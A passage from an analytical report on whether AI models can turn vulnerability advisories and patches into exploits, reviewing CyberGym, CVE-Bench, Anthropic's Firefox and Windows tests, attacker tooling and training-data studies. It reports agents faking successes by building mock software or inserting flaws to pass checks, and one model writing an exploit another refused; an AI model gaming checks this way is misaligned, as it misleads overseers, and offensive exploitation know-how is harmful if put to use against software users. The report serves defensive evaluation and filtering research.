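On CyberGym, with the same descriptions and source code, OpenAI's GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of the flaws without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9% without extended reasoning and improved only slightly with it. Models trained specifically to repair software reproduced at most 2.0%, even though they had practised on bug reports and real code, which suggests that attacking skill doesn't simply follow from coding skill. Wang and colleagues point out that fixing a bug often takes a small local change,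 whereas triggering one requires an input that gets from the program's entry point to the faulty line.

The software around the model affects success about as much as the model does. Liu and colleagues ran three agents with the same three models. With Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate within three tries ranged from 12.5% to 22.5% depending on the agent. With OpenHands, the best agent, it ranged from 13.8% to 22.5% depending on the model. The software had a larger effect in Ullah and colleagues' tests of CVE-GENIE. A single agent running OpenAI's o3 reproduced none of the 15 easy flaws, although it had the patch, advisory and PoC for each. When several agents divided the work, they reproduced all 15 from the same information, but only 5 without feedback between them.

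A low score doesn't prove that the text was insufficient. The o3 agent failed even with a published proof of concept, so a lack of information about the attack did not cause its failure.

All of these models are now old, and the 22.0% result, from 2025, is weak evidence of what a current model would score. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was turning Firefox patches into working exploits in Anthropic's tests. AI developers have adopted CyberGym for the system cards of new models, including Claude, Kimi and GLM, according to Wang and colleagues.

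### Why scores can be too high or too low

In July 2025, an audit found that CVE-Bench was giving agents credit they had not earned. *CyberEvolver* estimates that correcting the checks for SQL injection lowered the best result with a description from about 57.5% to about 12.5%, or from 23 of the 40 flaws to 5. Problems with another set of checks had raised the result to about 22.5%. A reader of the uncorrected score would have concluded that models could exploit most critical web flaws from a paragraph of text.

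Agents also produce false successes. In 2025, Weiss and Khayet built a system that uses an advisory and a patch to write an exploit and a small vulnerable application to test it on. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, they report 10 working exploits, each of which took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about $1. But at one point the system "exploited" a bug that it had itself written into the test application. They now also run every exploit against the patched version and discard any that still work. They don't say how many flaws the system attempted, so its success rate is unknown.

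CVE-GENIE's models sometimes built a mock version of the software when they couldn't install the real one, or added a flaw to make the software easier to exploit. When Ullah and colleagues removed the critics that check for such shortcuts, valid reproductions fell from 15 to 8 and false ones rose by 47%.

The definition of success can affect the measured rate as much as cheating can. In Liu and colleagues' tests where agents knew the exact file and line, the best combination wrote attack programs that ran without errors in 70.0% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21.3%. CyberGym requires that the patched version survive the input, to exclude crashes unrelated to the described flaw. Some agents caused such crashes, and ten of these turned out to be zero-days, but finding a different flaw doesn't count as turning a description into a PoC.

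Contamination, where the answer was already in the training data, could also affect these results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the flaws they used became public before the models' training cutoffs. Ullah and colleagues avoided this by choosing flaws newer than their models' cutoffs, and in the AXE experiments, GPT-4o's cutoff was seven months before the earliest flaw in CVE-Bench. Wang and colleagues added 139 recent flaws to CyberGym and found no strong effect of contamination, but that doesn't rule out an effect for web flaws with widely copied exploits.

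A solution can also leak through the prompt. CyberGym has four levels of difficulty:

- At level 0, the agent gets only the source code of the vulnerable version.
- Level 1 adds the description. Wang and colleagues treat this as the main test.
- Level 2 adds the record of function calls that led to the crash when the known PoC ran.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the patched source code.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 because levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Level 3 is still realistic, since attackers do read patches, but a level 3 score would be weak evidence of how well models can work from prose. The same caution applies to newer tests with a similar design. For example, in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents that have to spread through a network get only an address at the lowest level, and specific CVEs and hints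 at the highest.

Some experimental choices lower scores instead. Liu and colleagues did not let agents use a browser, although many web flaws are hard to reach without one. Their study and the one by Ullah and colleagues also set tight limits on time and money. A determined attacker would not accept these restrictions. Loose checks and contamination are a bigger problem for measuring what the text contributed, because they can produce successes that did not depend on it.

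### A test that would isolate the prose

Comparing CyberGym's levels 0 and 1 comes closest to isolating the effect of a written description, because the levels differ only in the description. But the agent has the source code at both levels, so the comparison measures how much a description helps an agent that can already read the program. Most of the descriptions also give both the location and the cause of the vulnerability, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

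A better test would keep the model and budget the same across runs, use flaws newer than the model's cutoff and allow no internet access. The researchers would write several texts about each flaw, none with code or attack steps: the type of flaw alone, a typical CVE entry, a vendor advisory and a full root-cause analysis. Some runs would get no text, and others a description of an unrelated flaw, to check that any benefit came from the content and not just from the hint that a flaw existed. Further runs would include a published PoC to measure how much operational content adds.

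The model would have to receive each text under three conditions: alone, with the source code, and with the source code and a running copy of the software. In the text-only condition, the model would submit one finished exploit, which the researchers would run on a hidden copy without telling the model the result. If a strong model failed with the text alone but succeeded with a running copy, removing details from the text would do little to stop an attacker who can install the software.

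The test would need several hundred flaws of different types, because 40 are too few to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 12.5% one. It would also need to count proofs of concept and working exploits separately.

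## How often models turn patches into exploits

Attackers seldom have to rely on a written description alone, because vendors usually publish a patch along with the advisory. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had turned 8 of 18 Firefox patches into working exploits, while an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, had turned none. No test on written descriptions has produced a comparable result against flaws this hard. A patch gives a model more information than an explanation does, so the result may not carry over to explanations.

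### What a patch gives away

The programmers of Quillbarrow Desk, the fictional product with the missing permission check, would probably fix it by adding one check to one function. The advisory doesn't name the function, but someone who compares versions 3.4 and 3.5 can see which function changed and what the new check tests. A patch therefore shows where the flaw is and what condition makes the program fail, so the reader doesn't have to rely on anyone's description.

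An update may also contain many changes unrelated to security. The changed lines don't show how an outsider's input reaches them or what an attacker gains. An advisory often states that gain and the access the attacker starts with, so the two sources complement each other.

Models can already turn patches into explanations. The internet company Akamai built a system of cooperating models that compares Microsoft's monthly patches with the old code and writes a root-cause report, including how an attacker could reach the flaw and what triggers it. In *Patch Wednesday*, Akamai counts more than 80% of the fully automated reports as successful. Withholding the explanation after a patch is released therefore hides little from an attacker with a good model. Finding the changed lines from a paragraph of explanation requires a precise paragraph and access to the code.

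### Exploits from patches before language models

Researchers automated part of this work long before language models could help. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues observed that programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check on the user's input. An input that fails the new check probably harms the old version.

The paper's running example is a program that adds 2 or 3 to a number the user supplies and reserves that much memory. If the number is close to the largest that fits in 32 bits, the sum wraps around to almost zero and the program reserves far too little. The patched version checks that the sum is larger than the original number. Only three of about 4.3 billion possible inputs fail this check. Random guessing would almost never find one of them, but software can calculate them from the check.

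The system first listed the checks that the patch had added. For each one, it expressed as a formula what an input must satisfy to reach the check and fail it, and passed the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The researchers then confirmed the result on the unpatched program. Writing *P* for the old program, *P′* for the patched one and φ for a safety rule, such as "user input must not overwrite a return address", they wanted an input *x* for which

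φ(*P*(*x*)) = unsafe and φ(*P′*(*x*)) = safe.

CyberGym and Anthropic's Firefox tests apply much the same criterion to crashes.

Brumley and colleagues tested their method on five flaws in Microsoft programs and produced an exploit for each, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. As far as they knew, three of the five had no public exploit. However, they count any input that breaks the safety rule as an exploit, so a crash is enough. A security blogger immediately objected in Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that this is not a "working exploit" and that the paper automates only one of many steps, and only in certain cases.

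The objection to the definition is fair, but it slightly understates the results. One of the five exploits read files in protected folders, which already helps an attacker. Another froze the whole system. The other three at first only crashed a program, and the researchers report taking control of it by repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to be laid out as the exploit expected. They describe this step in only a few sentences, so it is hard to tell how much of it was automatic. The method also had a narrow scope. It could not work from a patch that fixed an overflow by enlarging the memory area without adding a check.

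This software could derive a trigger from a patch, although it could not process English and had never been given an advisory. So a language model's ability to do the same doesn't show that it learned anything from security writing.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

The 18 Firefox patches in the study by Xiao and colleagues all fixed flaws in SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine, where real attacks on browsers commonly begin. The model worked in a container with a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It received the code changes, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two runnable copies of the engine, from before and after the fix. Both copies were set up to report memory errors. The researchers withheld the advisory and the finder's proof of concept. They also removed each patch's regression test, which can closely resemble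 a proof of concept.

Six models had three attempts at each patch. Mythos Preview produced 14 PoCs, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8 produced 11 and Opus 4.5 only 2. To test consistency, the researchers then gave the three best models 50 attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on one each.

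To test exploitation separately, the researchers started each attempt from a working PoC and again allowed three attempts. An exploit had to read a secret from a file outside the engine's sandbox. Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other two models wrote none.

Windows is harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. For 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the model received the compiled files from before and after the patch, the public function names, an automatic reconstruction of the old code and a list of the changed functions. In this test it also got Microsoft's short advisory. It could test its programs on the vulnerable version of Windows, as a user with few rights.

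A Windows PoC counted if it crashed the machine, and a full exploit counted if it raised a user to SYSTEM, the account with full control. The researchers recompiled every submission and ran it on a fresh machine. A separate language model then checked for cheating and for attacks that relied on a different flaw. Mythos Preview produced 18 PoCs within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It also produced 8 full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 produced 15 PoCs and no full exploits.

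Attackers used to need much longer. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw. In a 2020 analysis of 25 n-days that Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 took a month or more to exploit. Mozilla is fast by industry standards, but it took a median of 19 days to release the patches in this study after publishing the changed code. An attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could have used that time to build an exploit.

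Microsoft's advisories were a poor guide to the model's results. They rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those. The ratings predict exploitation, not whether a proof of concept can be built, but the model also achieved a full escalation with one flaw rated "unlikely".

Several features of the study limit what follows from it:

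- The Firefox tests ran on the engine by itself. An attacker who takes over the engine in a real browser still has to get past the browser's other protections, usually with another flaw. *ExploitGym*, a separate benchmark of exploit writing, suggests that such defences don't stop models altogether, since agents kept a "non-trivial" success rate with widely used ones switched on.
- The researchers had switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. The results show what those models are able to do, and a customer might not get them to do it.
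- Anthropic tested its own models. It wrote the graders, chose the flaws partly because success was easy to check, and has a commercial interest in how capable its models look.
- The researchers state that the flaws were newer than every model's knowledge cutoff only for Windows. Recall probably matters little for Firefox all the same, because a model that had seen the fix in training would have learned mostly what was in its prompt anyway.

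Nobody ran the models without the patch, which is a more serious gap for the question about explanations. Mythos Preview finds zero-days, so it might have found some of these flaws unaided. The study therefore doesn't measure how much the patch contributed to the models' results.

### The same patches with different models

Because every model received the same material for a given patch, the differences between them can't come from the text.

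| Model | Firefox PoCs (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows PoCs (of 21) | Windows privilege escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.5 mainly at triggering flaws, and Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.8 mainly at exploiting them. Mythos Preview produced only three more PoCs than Opus 4.8 for each target, but six more exploits for Firefox and eight more for Windows.

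On Windows, Opus 4.8 failed late. In several attempts it found how to read and write the kernel's memory and where the kernel was located, but could not combine these into control of the machine. No plausible advisory or root-cause analysis would have supplied the missing step, because such texts describe the flaw, and the step concerns what to do after exploiting it. Mythos Preview worked out the step on its own from the same material.

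People who argue that explanations leave out the hard part were therefore right, and the omission kept Opus 4.8 from writing working exploits. It was less of an obstacle for Mythos Preview, which still failed to write an exploit for 6 of the 14 Firefox flaws and 10 of the 18 Windows flaws that it could trigger.

The comparison doesn't show why Mythos Preview is better. It may have read more security writing than Opus 4.8, or it may reason better over long tasks. Comparing the two halves of the study doesn't show what the Windows advisories added, either. Opus 4.8 produced PoCs for a larger share of the Windows flaws, where it had an advisory but no source code, than of the Firefox flaws, where it had source code but no advisory. But the two halves also tested different flaws under different rules. Rerunning the Windows tests without the advisories would have been an easy way to measure their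 effect.

### What attackers have done with patches

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) published the first report of attackers who had automated the whole sequence. Google's analysts found a system called exploit_agent, connected to several language models, on a server left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch announcement, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. The server also held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords and installing back doors.

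The analysts saw the software, the scripts and the stolen data. They inferred from records about the victims that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and comments in Russian suggest that the operator speaks Russian. It is less clear how well the system worked. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, calls it the first case her team has identified in which an attacker automated everything from finding the flaw to gaining access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, says more cautiously in the same article that the system was "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in".

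Costello's wording fits the physical evidence better. The data may have been stolen using exploits that the system wrote, but the same machine held password-guessing scripts, so it may also have been stolen by simpler means. A comment in a configuration file describes the system as a "pilot". The discovery is good evidence that attackers now try to automate turning patches into break-ins, but it provides no success rate to compare with Anthropic's.

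Google's other main example is PaperCut, a print management program with two flaws that together let outsiders run commands without logging in. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* dates the attacks to August 2026 and cites the monitoring company GreyNoise for a campaign that began four days after the flaws were disclosed and hit hundreds of organizations. It says only that the attacker "likely" used AI to build and test the exploits. Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits* instead reports that attackers used language models to reverse-engineer the patches in September. The campaign is well attested, but the use of AI is an inference, and the accounts don't agree that the attackers started from the patches. They could equally have started from the disclosure, which would make this evidence about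 explanations rather than patches.

Attackers may use code and prose together. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that models are so useful against n-days because the attacker can concentrate on a limited set of sources, namely versions of the code, release notes, security research and PoC code. These sources include code, prose and operational content, so we can't tell from a successful attack which of them the model needed.

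These flaws also tend to be easier to exploit than Anthropic's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes Google as saying that attack frameworks now in circulation find and exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities" and adjust their tactics based on results. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly pursue the same known, unfixed flaws as before, but faster and on a larger scale. For such flaws, a trigger is often most of the exploit, and a short description may be nearly as useful as a patch.

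### From patches back to prose

The patch evidence applies best to descriptive explanations at the step from PoC to working exploit. In the Firefox tests, each attempt at this step began with a working PoC, so the patch was of little further use. It makes little difference whether an attacker got the PoC from a patch, from a root-cause analysis or by searching for the flaw. If a prose explanation is good enough for Mythos Preview to produce a PoC for a flaw of this kind, the model could probably turn that PoC into an exploit about as often as it did with patches.

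Prose and patches differ mainly in how much they help a model get to a PoC. A detailed root-cause analysis reveals nearly as much as a patch, so the 14 PoCs from 18 Firefox patches are a reasonable guide to what a model could do with such an analysis and the code, though they don't measure it directly. If an advisory gives only the product, the type of flaw and the severity, the model would have to search the whole program, and its success would depend on how well it finds zero-days. If the program runs only on the vendor's own servers, an outsider has neither code nor patch, and Anthropic's results hardly apply.

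One anecdote suggests that a vague description can be enough for a model to exploit an easy flaw. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy proposed a fix for a web library and within ten minutes saw strangers probing his server for exactly that bug. Claude had refused to write an exploit for him, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one in under a minute from "only a vague description". The bug was a path traversal, which lets a request reach files outside the intended folder. Such attacks are short and very well documented, so the description had to supply little beyond where to look. The probes are weaker evidence still, because the strangers may have read the proposed fix.

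Attackers also give models explanations of flaws other than the one they are attacking. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers experimenting with a Claude add-on containing a digest of more than 85,000 vulnerability cases that the Chinese bug bounty platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. The old cases are meant to steer the model towards logic flaws that it might otherwise overlook in new code. Google reports no success rate, and a digest of real cases may well include operational content. But the attackers evidently expected a model to learn something general from the old cases, and they supplied them in the prompt, where filtering the training data could not remove them.

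## Whether explanations read in training become the ability to attack

A developer who keeps attack explanations in the pretraining data gives a model material similar to the WooYun cases, but the tests on descriptions and patches didn't examine learning from pretraining data.

A model that can exploit a flaw when a description of it is in the prompt might fail if it had only read that description in training. When the description is in the prompt, the model can draw on every word of it while it works. In training, the description is one of many millions of documents that each slightly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. When a user later asks for an attack, the model has to recall the relevant part of what it learned without seeing the text again.

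### What the knowledge cutoff rules out

Suppose a model's training data ends in January and the maker of Quillbarrow Desk publishes an advisory about the product's missing permission check in June. The model can't have read the advisory in training, so explanations in its training data can help an attacker here only if they taught the model something general about missing permission checks.

For flaws announced before January, a model that has memorized the advisory saves an attacker little more than a search. The case for filtering explanations out of training data therefore depends on the general lessons a model learns from them.

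The argument has some exceptions. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the advisory, so traces of a flaw can reach the training data before anyone announces it. Some new flaws are also near copies of old ones, for instance when the first fix was incomplete, and memorized details of the old flaw may then be almost as useful as details of the new one.

The same argument applies to exploit scripts. A script for one flaw seldom works on another, so training on scripts helps a model attack new flaws mainly by teaching it the techniques the scripts demonstrate. A developer deciding what to filter has to compare the general lessons in scripts with those in explanations, and the two probably differ.

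Knowing that something is true is different from knowing how to do something. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) tests the two separately. In the first test, a model has to recall arbitrary sequences from its training, so only memory helps. In the second, the model gets a network of connected points in its prompt and has to list the connections in the order a certain search procedure would visit them. The model trains on 256,000 examples of each procedure and is then tested on 10,000 examples with new networks. It can't have memorized those answers, so a high score means it learned the procedure.

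Attack explanations consist almost entirely of facts, such as that Quillbarrow Desk 3.4 lacks a permission check. Finding the unchecked function in an unfamiliar program and getting it to run takes procedural skill. The worry is that a model can learn this skill from factual text, or can work out the facts an explanation leaves out and use skills it already has.

### Facts that no document states

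The Paris experiment in *Connecting the Dots* shows how far out-of-context reasoning can go. The training documents called Paris "City 50337" and gave its distances from known cities. These cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single document revealed the answer, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (continued training the finished model) on 5,045 such documents for each of five hidden cities, then asked it to name each city without first reasoning in writing.

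The model named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over the five. It also gave the correct local food a 57% probability when the other options came from neighbouring countries. No training document mentioned food, so the model had to combine the inferred location with what it already knew about the place.

The other four tasks have the same structure but hide different things.

| Task | What each training document showed | What the model had to infer | Result |
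|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction between a hidden city and a known one | Which city it was | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | The outcome of one coin flip | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models leaned the right way between a bias of 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Correct definitions for most simple functions, trouble with more complex ones |
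| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, with no names | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden zeros and ones was odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability on the correct values |

The researchers usually compared each result with the model's answers to the same question about a different hidden item, to check that the model wasn't just guessing common answers. The coin task required the most evidence, because reliably distinguishing a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 takes at least about 122 flips.

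In all five tasks, training on the documents worked better than putting them in the prompt. This doesn't show that training is better in general, because the prompt held at most 200 documents, while training used up to 32,000 relevant ones. The researchers also didn't let the model reason in writing about the documents in the prompt, and they chose the tasks to demonstrate learning from training. But the result does show that a model can extract something from thousands of scattered hints that it can't extract from a few hundred.

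GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. Even so, the researchers thought 2024 models were unlikely to show the ability where it would matter for safety, because that would take much more complex reasoning. Their data were also unusually clean, while real training data contain many irrelevant documents. Those documents could make the inference harder, although the researchers suggest that greater variety could also make it easier.

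### Where combining facts breaks down

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, got almost the opposite result with a task that looks easier. They invented people with names such as BlissfulHarbor and trained models on pairs of facts that imply a third. For example, if one person was born in 2010 and a second was born in the same year, the model should be able to give the second person's birth year. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 until it could recall more than 90% of the training facts.

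The model then answered the questions about implied facts at roughly chance level, scoring 50.8% where guessing gives 50% and 5.0% where guessing gives 5%. With the same facts in the prompt, it scored between 85% and 100%. Neither placing the two facts next to each other in the training text nor 10,000 examples of the required reasoning helped much. Four other models of similar size or smaller did no better.

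The outcomes probably differ because of what training rewards. A model that has worked out where City 50337 lies can predict every later distance more accurately, so training favours the inference. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, working out the implied birth year didn't make the training documents any easier to predict. If this explanation is right, training on security text should favour learning how a class of flaw works, because that helps the model predict the next root-cause analysis of such a flaw. It should not similarly favour working out the exploit that an advisory omits, unless exploits of that kind appear elsewhere in the data.

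*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. The Paris result fits this, since the model combined a newly inferred location with what it already knew about France. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports from its survey of earlier work that a model often retrieves the intermediate fact correctly in its early layers but doesn't use it in the later ones.

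The number of facts a model must combine also matters. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented people and their relationships, then asked questions the models had to answer immediately, such as who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor was. The models learned to combine two facts, but to exceed 80% accuracy on the larger of two data sets, they needed 10 times as many practice questions for three facts and 100 times as many for four.

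The growth comes from the number of possible combinations. With 20 kinds of relationship, there are 20² = 400 ways to chain two of them and 20⁴ = 160,000 ways to chain four. When the researchers allowed only one relationship in each of the first two positions, the model learned the four-step task from the original amount of data. Teaching the shorter questions first also reduced the data needed, but didn't remove the growth.

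The 2024 results are now largely out of date as a measure of what models can do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested newer models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death, again without letting them write out their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, slightly more than its successor, Opus 4.5. The models already knew the facts in these questions well, so the scores don't show that the difficulty with newly learned facts has gone away.

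There is some evidence that explanations read in training can become the ability to attack. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares facts learned by fine-tuning with facts in the prompt. When a model writes out what follows from the training documents and those inferences are added to the training data, fine-tuning can generalize better than the prompt does. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the weaker generalization of ordinary fine-tuning to the form in which it stores a fact, which suits stating the fact as an answer but not using it as a step towards another one. When facts were written in a suitable form, the model combined them more often than facts it already knew.

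Public security writing may already have some of this variety, since an important flaw gets an advisory, several blog posts, detection rules and perhaps a conference talk, each with a different emphasis. If a developer has a model expand the retained explanations into more training text, the added text could strengthen the inferences the filter was meant to prevent.

### When the model reasons before it answers

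In most of these experiments, the researchers stopped models from writing out their reasoning, because they wanted to know what a model can combine without it. An attacker has no reason to impose that limit. Agents that write exploits produce long chains of reasoning, and once a model writes down a fact it remembers, that fact is in its context. Models are good at combining facts in their context.

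Hu and colleagues tried a simple version of this by training the model to state the relevant facts before answering. Its accuracy at judging whether two people were born in the same year rose to 93.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could recall each birth year, and comparing them was easy once both were written down.

On the other two kinds of question, the scores stayed close to chance. The model first had to recall who else was born in the same year as the person in the question, and it never recalled the right person. Models that have learned a relationship in one direction often can't retrieve it in the other, a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

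The order in which an explanation presents a flaw could therefore matter for attacks. A document that names a flaw and then explains its cause prepares a model to answer questions about that flaw, but someone attacking new code needs to go from the code to the flaw. Unlike a CVE entry, a root-cause analysis that quotes the faulty lines and then explains what is wrong with them gives practice in that direction. Defenders would most like a model to learn from these same analyses, because they also start from the code when they review it.

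### From descriptions to skills

Combining facts is different from learning to do something. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model can learn a procedure by reading it. They generated small Python functions that turn one integer into another. For 100 of these functions, the training data contained the code and 30 worked examples, and for another 100 it contained only the code. The researchers then asked the model to apply the code-only functions to particular inputs without showing it the code again.

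Reading the code alone had almost no effect, and neither did practice on the first 100 functions alone. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored zero before training because the functions were invented. After it trained on the code and examples together and then read the code of the other functions, it calculated the correct result 37% of the time. Following the combined training, reading one function's code was as effective as up to 100 worked examples.

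So a model can turn descriptive text into a skill, but only if it has learned from practice how such text relates to action. Commercial models get plenty of this practice when developers train them to program, usually after they have read most of their text. Cook and colleagues tested that order too. A model that first read all the functions and then practised on some of them could afterwards carry out others it had only read about. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets rewarded for correct results, worked better than imitating solutions.

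Several details make the result less worrying for attack explanations. The models learned more from code than from an equivalent description in English, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Putting the instructions in the prompt was still more reliable than training on them. On familiar kinds of programming puzzles, reading first and practising later gave about the same result as practice alone. Most importantly, each function fully specified what to do. An attack explanation omits the procedure, so the code in this experiment is closer to operational content than to an advisory. Cook and colleagues nevertheless conclude that instructions in training data could cause unintended behaviour, and recommend careful filtering.

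Descriptions may also help a model learn faster later on. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, without any sample conversations. One of the chatbots, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then trained the model in seven rounds on answers with more and more words of this kind. After four rounds, half the words in the model's answers began with a vowel. A model that had not read the descriptions needed all seven rounds to reach the same share.

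If exploitation works the same way, a model that has read thousands of explanations might need less practice to become a good attacker, even if it could do little with them before practising. But the evidence comes from one odd habit in one model, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no benefit. The comparison model had no preliminary fine-tuning, so some of the difference could come from the additional training rather than the content of the descriptions. In a separate test, the researchers showed GPT-4o sample answers and asked for its name and behaviour. It recognized itself as Pangolin in at least 84% of cases, up from 49% without samples, but it didn't reliably recognize the other two.

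*From Execution to Capability* (2026) tested written procedures on scientific problems. A stronger model solved problems with and without the procedures, and a model with nine billion parameters then trained on the solutions. Before training, and with no procedure in its prompt, the small model solved 8.75% of the problems. It solved 13.75% after training on solutions produced without the procedures, and 20% after training on those produced with them. On problems kept out of the development set, the rates were 3.3%, 6.7% and 10%, consistent with one, two and three problems out of 30. Its accuracy on the individual steps of those problems fell slightly. The procedures seem to have helped, but mostly on familiar problems, and the model learned from worked solutions, which an attack explanation doesn't contain.

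All of these researchers added text to a finished model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied pretraining itself in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They sampled five million pretraining documents and estimated how much each one had affected two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The method approximates the effect of removing a document and retraining the model.

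For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, they contained it 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger. The influential documents instead showed how to solve problems of the same type. To calculate the slope of a line, for instance, the models drew on formulas and code for calculating slopes. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others with different numbers. Code was strongly overrepresented among the influential documents.

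This fits the view that models learn skills from demonstrations and general procedures, and that they draw on many documents for a skill but may need only a few for a fact. Removing a few hundred writeups would then make little difference to a model's skill at exploitation, while removing a whole category might make more. However, the mathematics was at school level, and the sample covered only part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample could have mattered more, though they think this unlikely. None of their questions involved security, so the study can't show whether exploit writing depends on exploit scripts, explanations or ordinary programming.

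### From cities and functions to exploits

For a flaw disclosed after the cutoff, an attack consists of steps that depend on facts and skills to different degrees.

Recognizing the flaw depends most on what explanations teach. Explanations describe the same kinds of mistake in thousands of programs, so training on root-cause analyses probably helps a model recognize those mistakes in new code.

The model has to trace the new program's code from its external inputs to the faulty line to find the entry point and the trigger. No training document can contain this path, because nobody had described the flaw when the training data ended, so the model has to read the code and work out what an input will do. It can learn to do this from ordinary programming text and debugging practice, so removing security writing would probably affect this step least.

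Turning a crash into control requires both knowledge of techniques and skill in using them. A writeup may describe an established technique in enough detail for a model to remember that it exists and when it applies. At this step, a model might also infer from scattered hints what a filter has removed, as in *Connecting the Dots*. But Claude Opus 4.8 lacked skill at the last step in Anthropic's Windows tests, and reading descriptions of techniques seems a poor way to acquire that skill.

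Setting up an environment and making the exploit reliable depend on the particular system, and an agent learns about that system by running the program. Explanations in the training data can add little beyond a general idea of what tends to go wrong.

On this evidence, explanations in the training data most likely make a model better at recognizing flaws, may help it choose a technique, and add little to the remaining steps. This supports the view that explanations leave out the hard part, though a model can get the missing skill elsewhere. But almost all the evidence comes from experiments with arithmetic, invented people and chatbots. Practice on security tasks might help a model use more of what it has read than these experiments suggest.

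### An experiment with three models

A developer could settle much of this by training three models that differ only in their security text:

- The *full* model trains on everything, including exploit scripts and step-by-step procedures.
- The *explanations-only* model trains on the same data without the operational content.
- The *no-security* model trains on neither operational content nor explanations.

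The developer would replace whatever is missing with the same amount of ordinary text and code, so that all three models train on equally large data sets. Otherwise, a model might do worse simply because it had seen less code. All three would then get identical practice in programming and using tools. Cook and colleagues found that reading helps mainly when combined with practice, so the developer should test each model before and after a period of practice on security tasks.

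The test would use flaws that became public after the training cutoff. Each model would get the program's source code and a running copy but no internet access, and would be tested once with the advisory in the prompt and once without. The developer would count recognized flaws, proofs of concept and working exploits separately. The developer would also measure how well each model reviews code and analyses incidents, because a filter that weakens attack and defence equally has little benefit.

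The three answers predict different results:

| Condition | If the explanation is enough | If it leaves out the hard part | If the ability comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws, no advisory | The explanations-only model exploits nearly as many as the full model, and far more than the no-security model | The explanations-only model recognizes more flaws than the no-security model but exploits few more; the full model exploits clearly more than both | All three models exploit about the same number |
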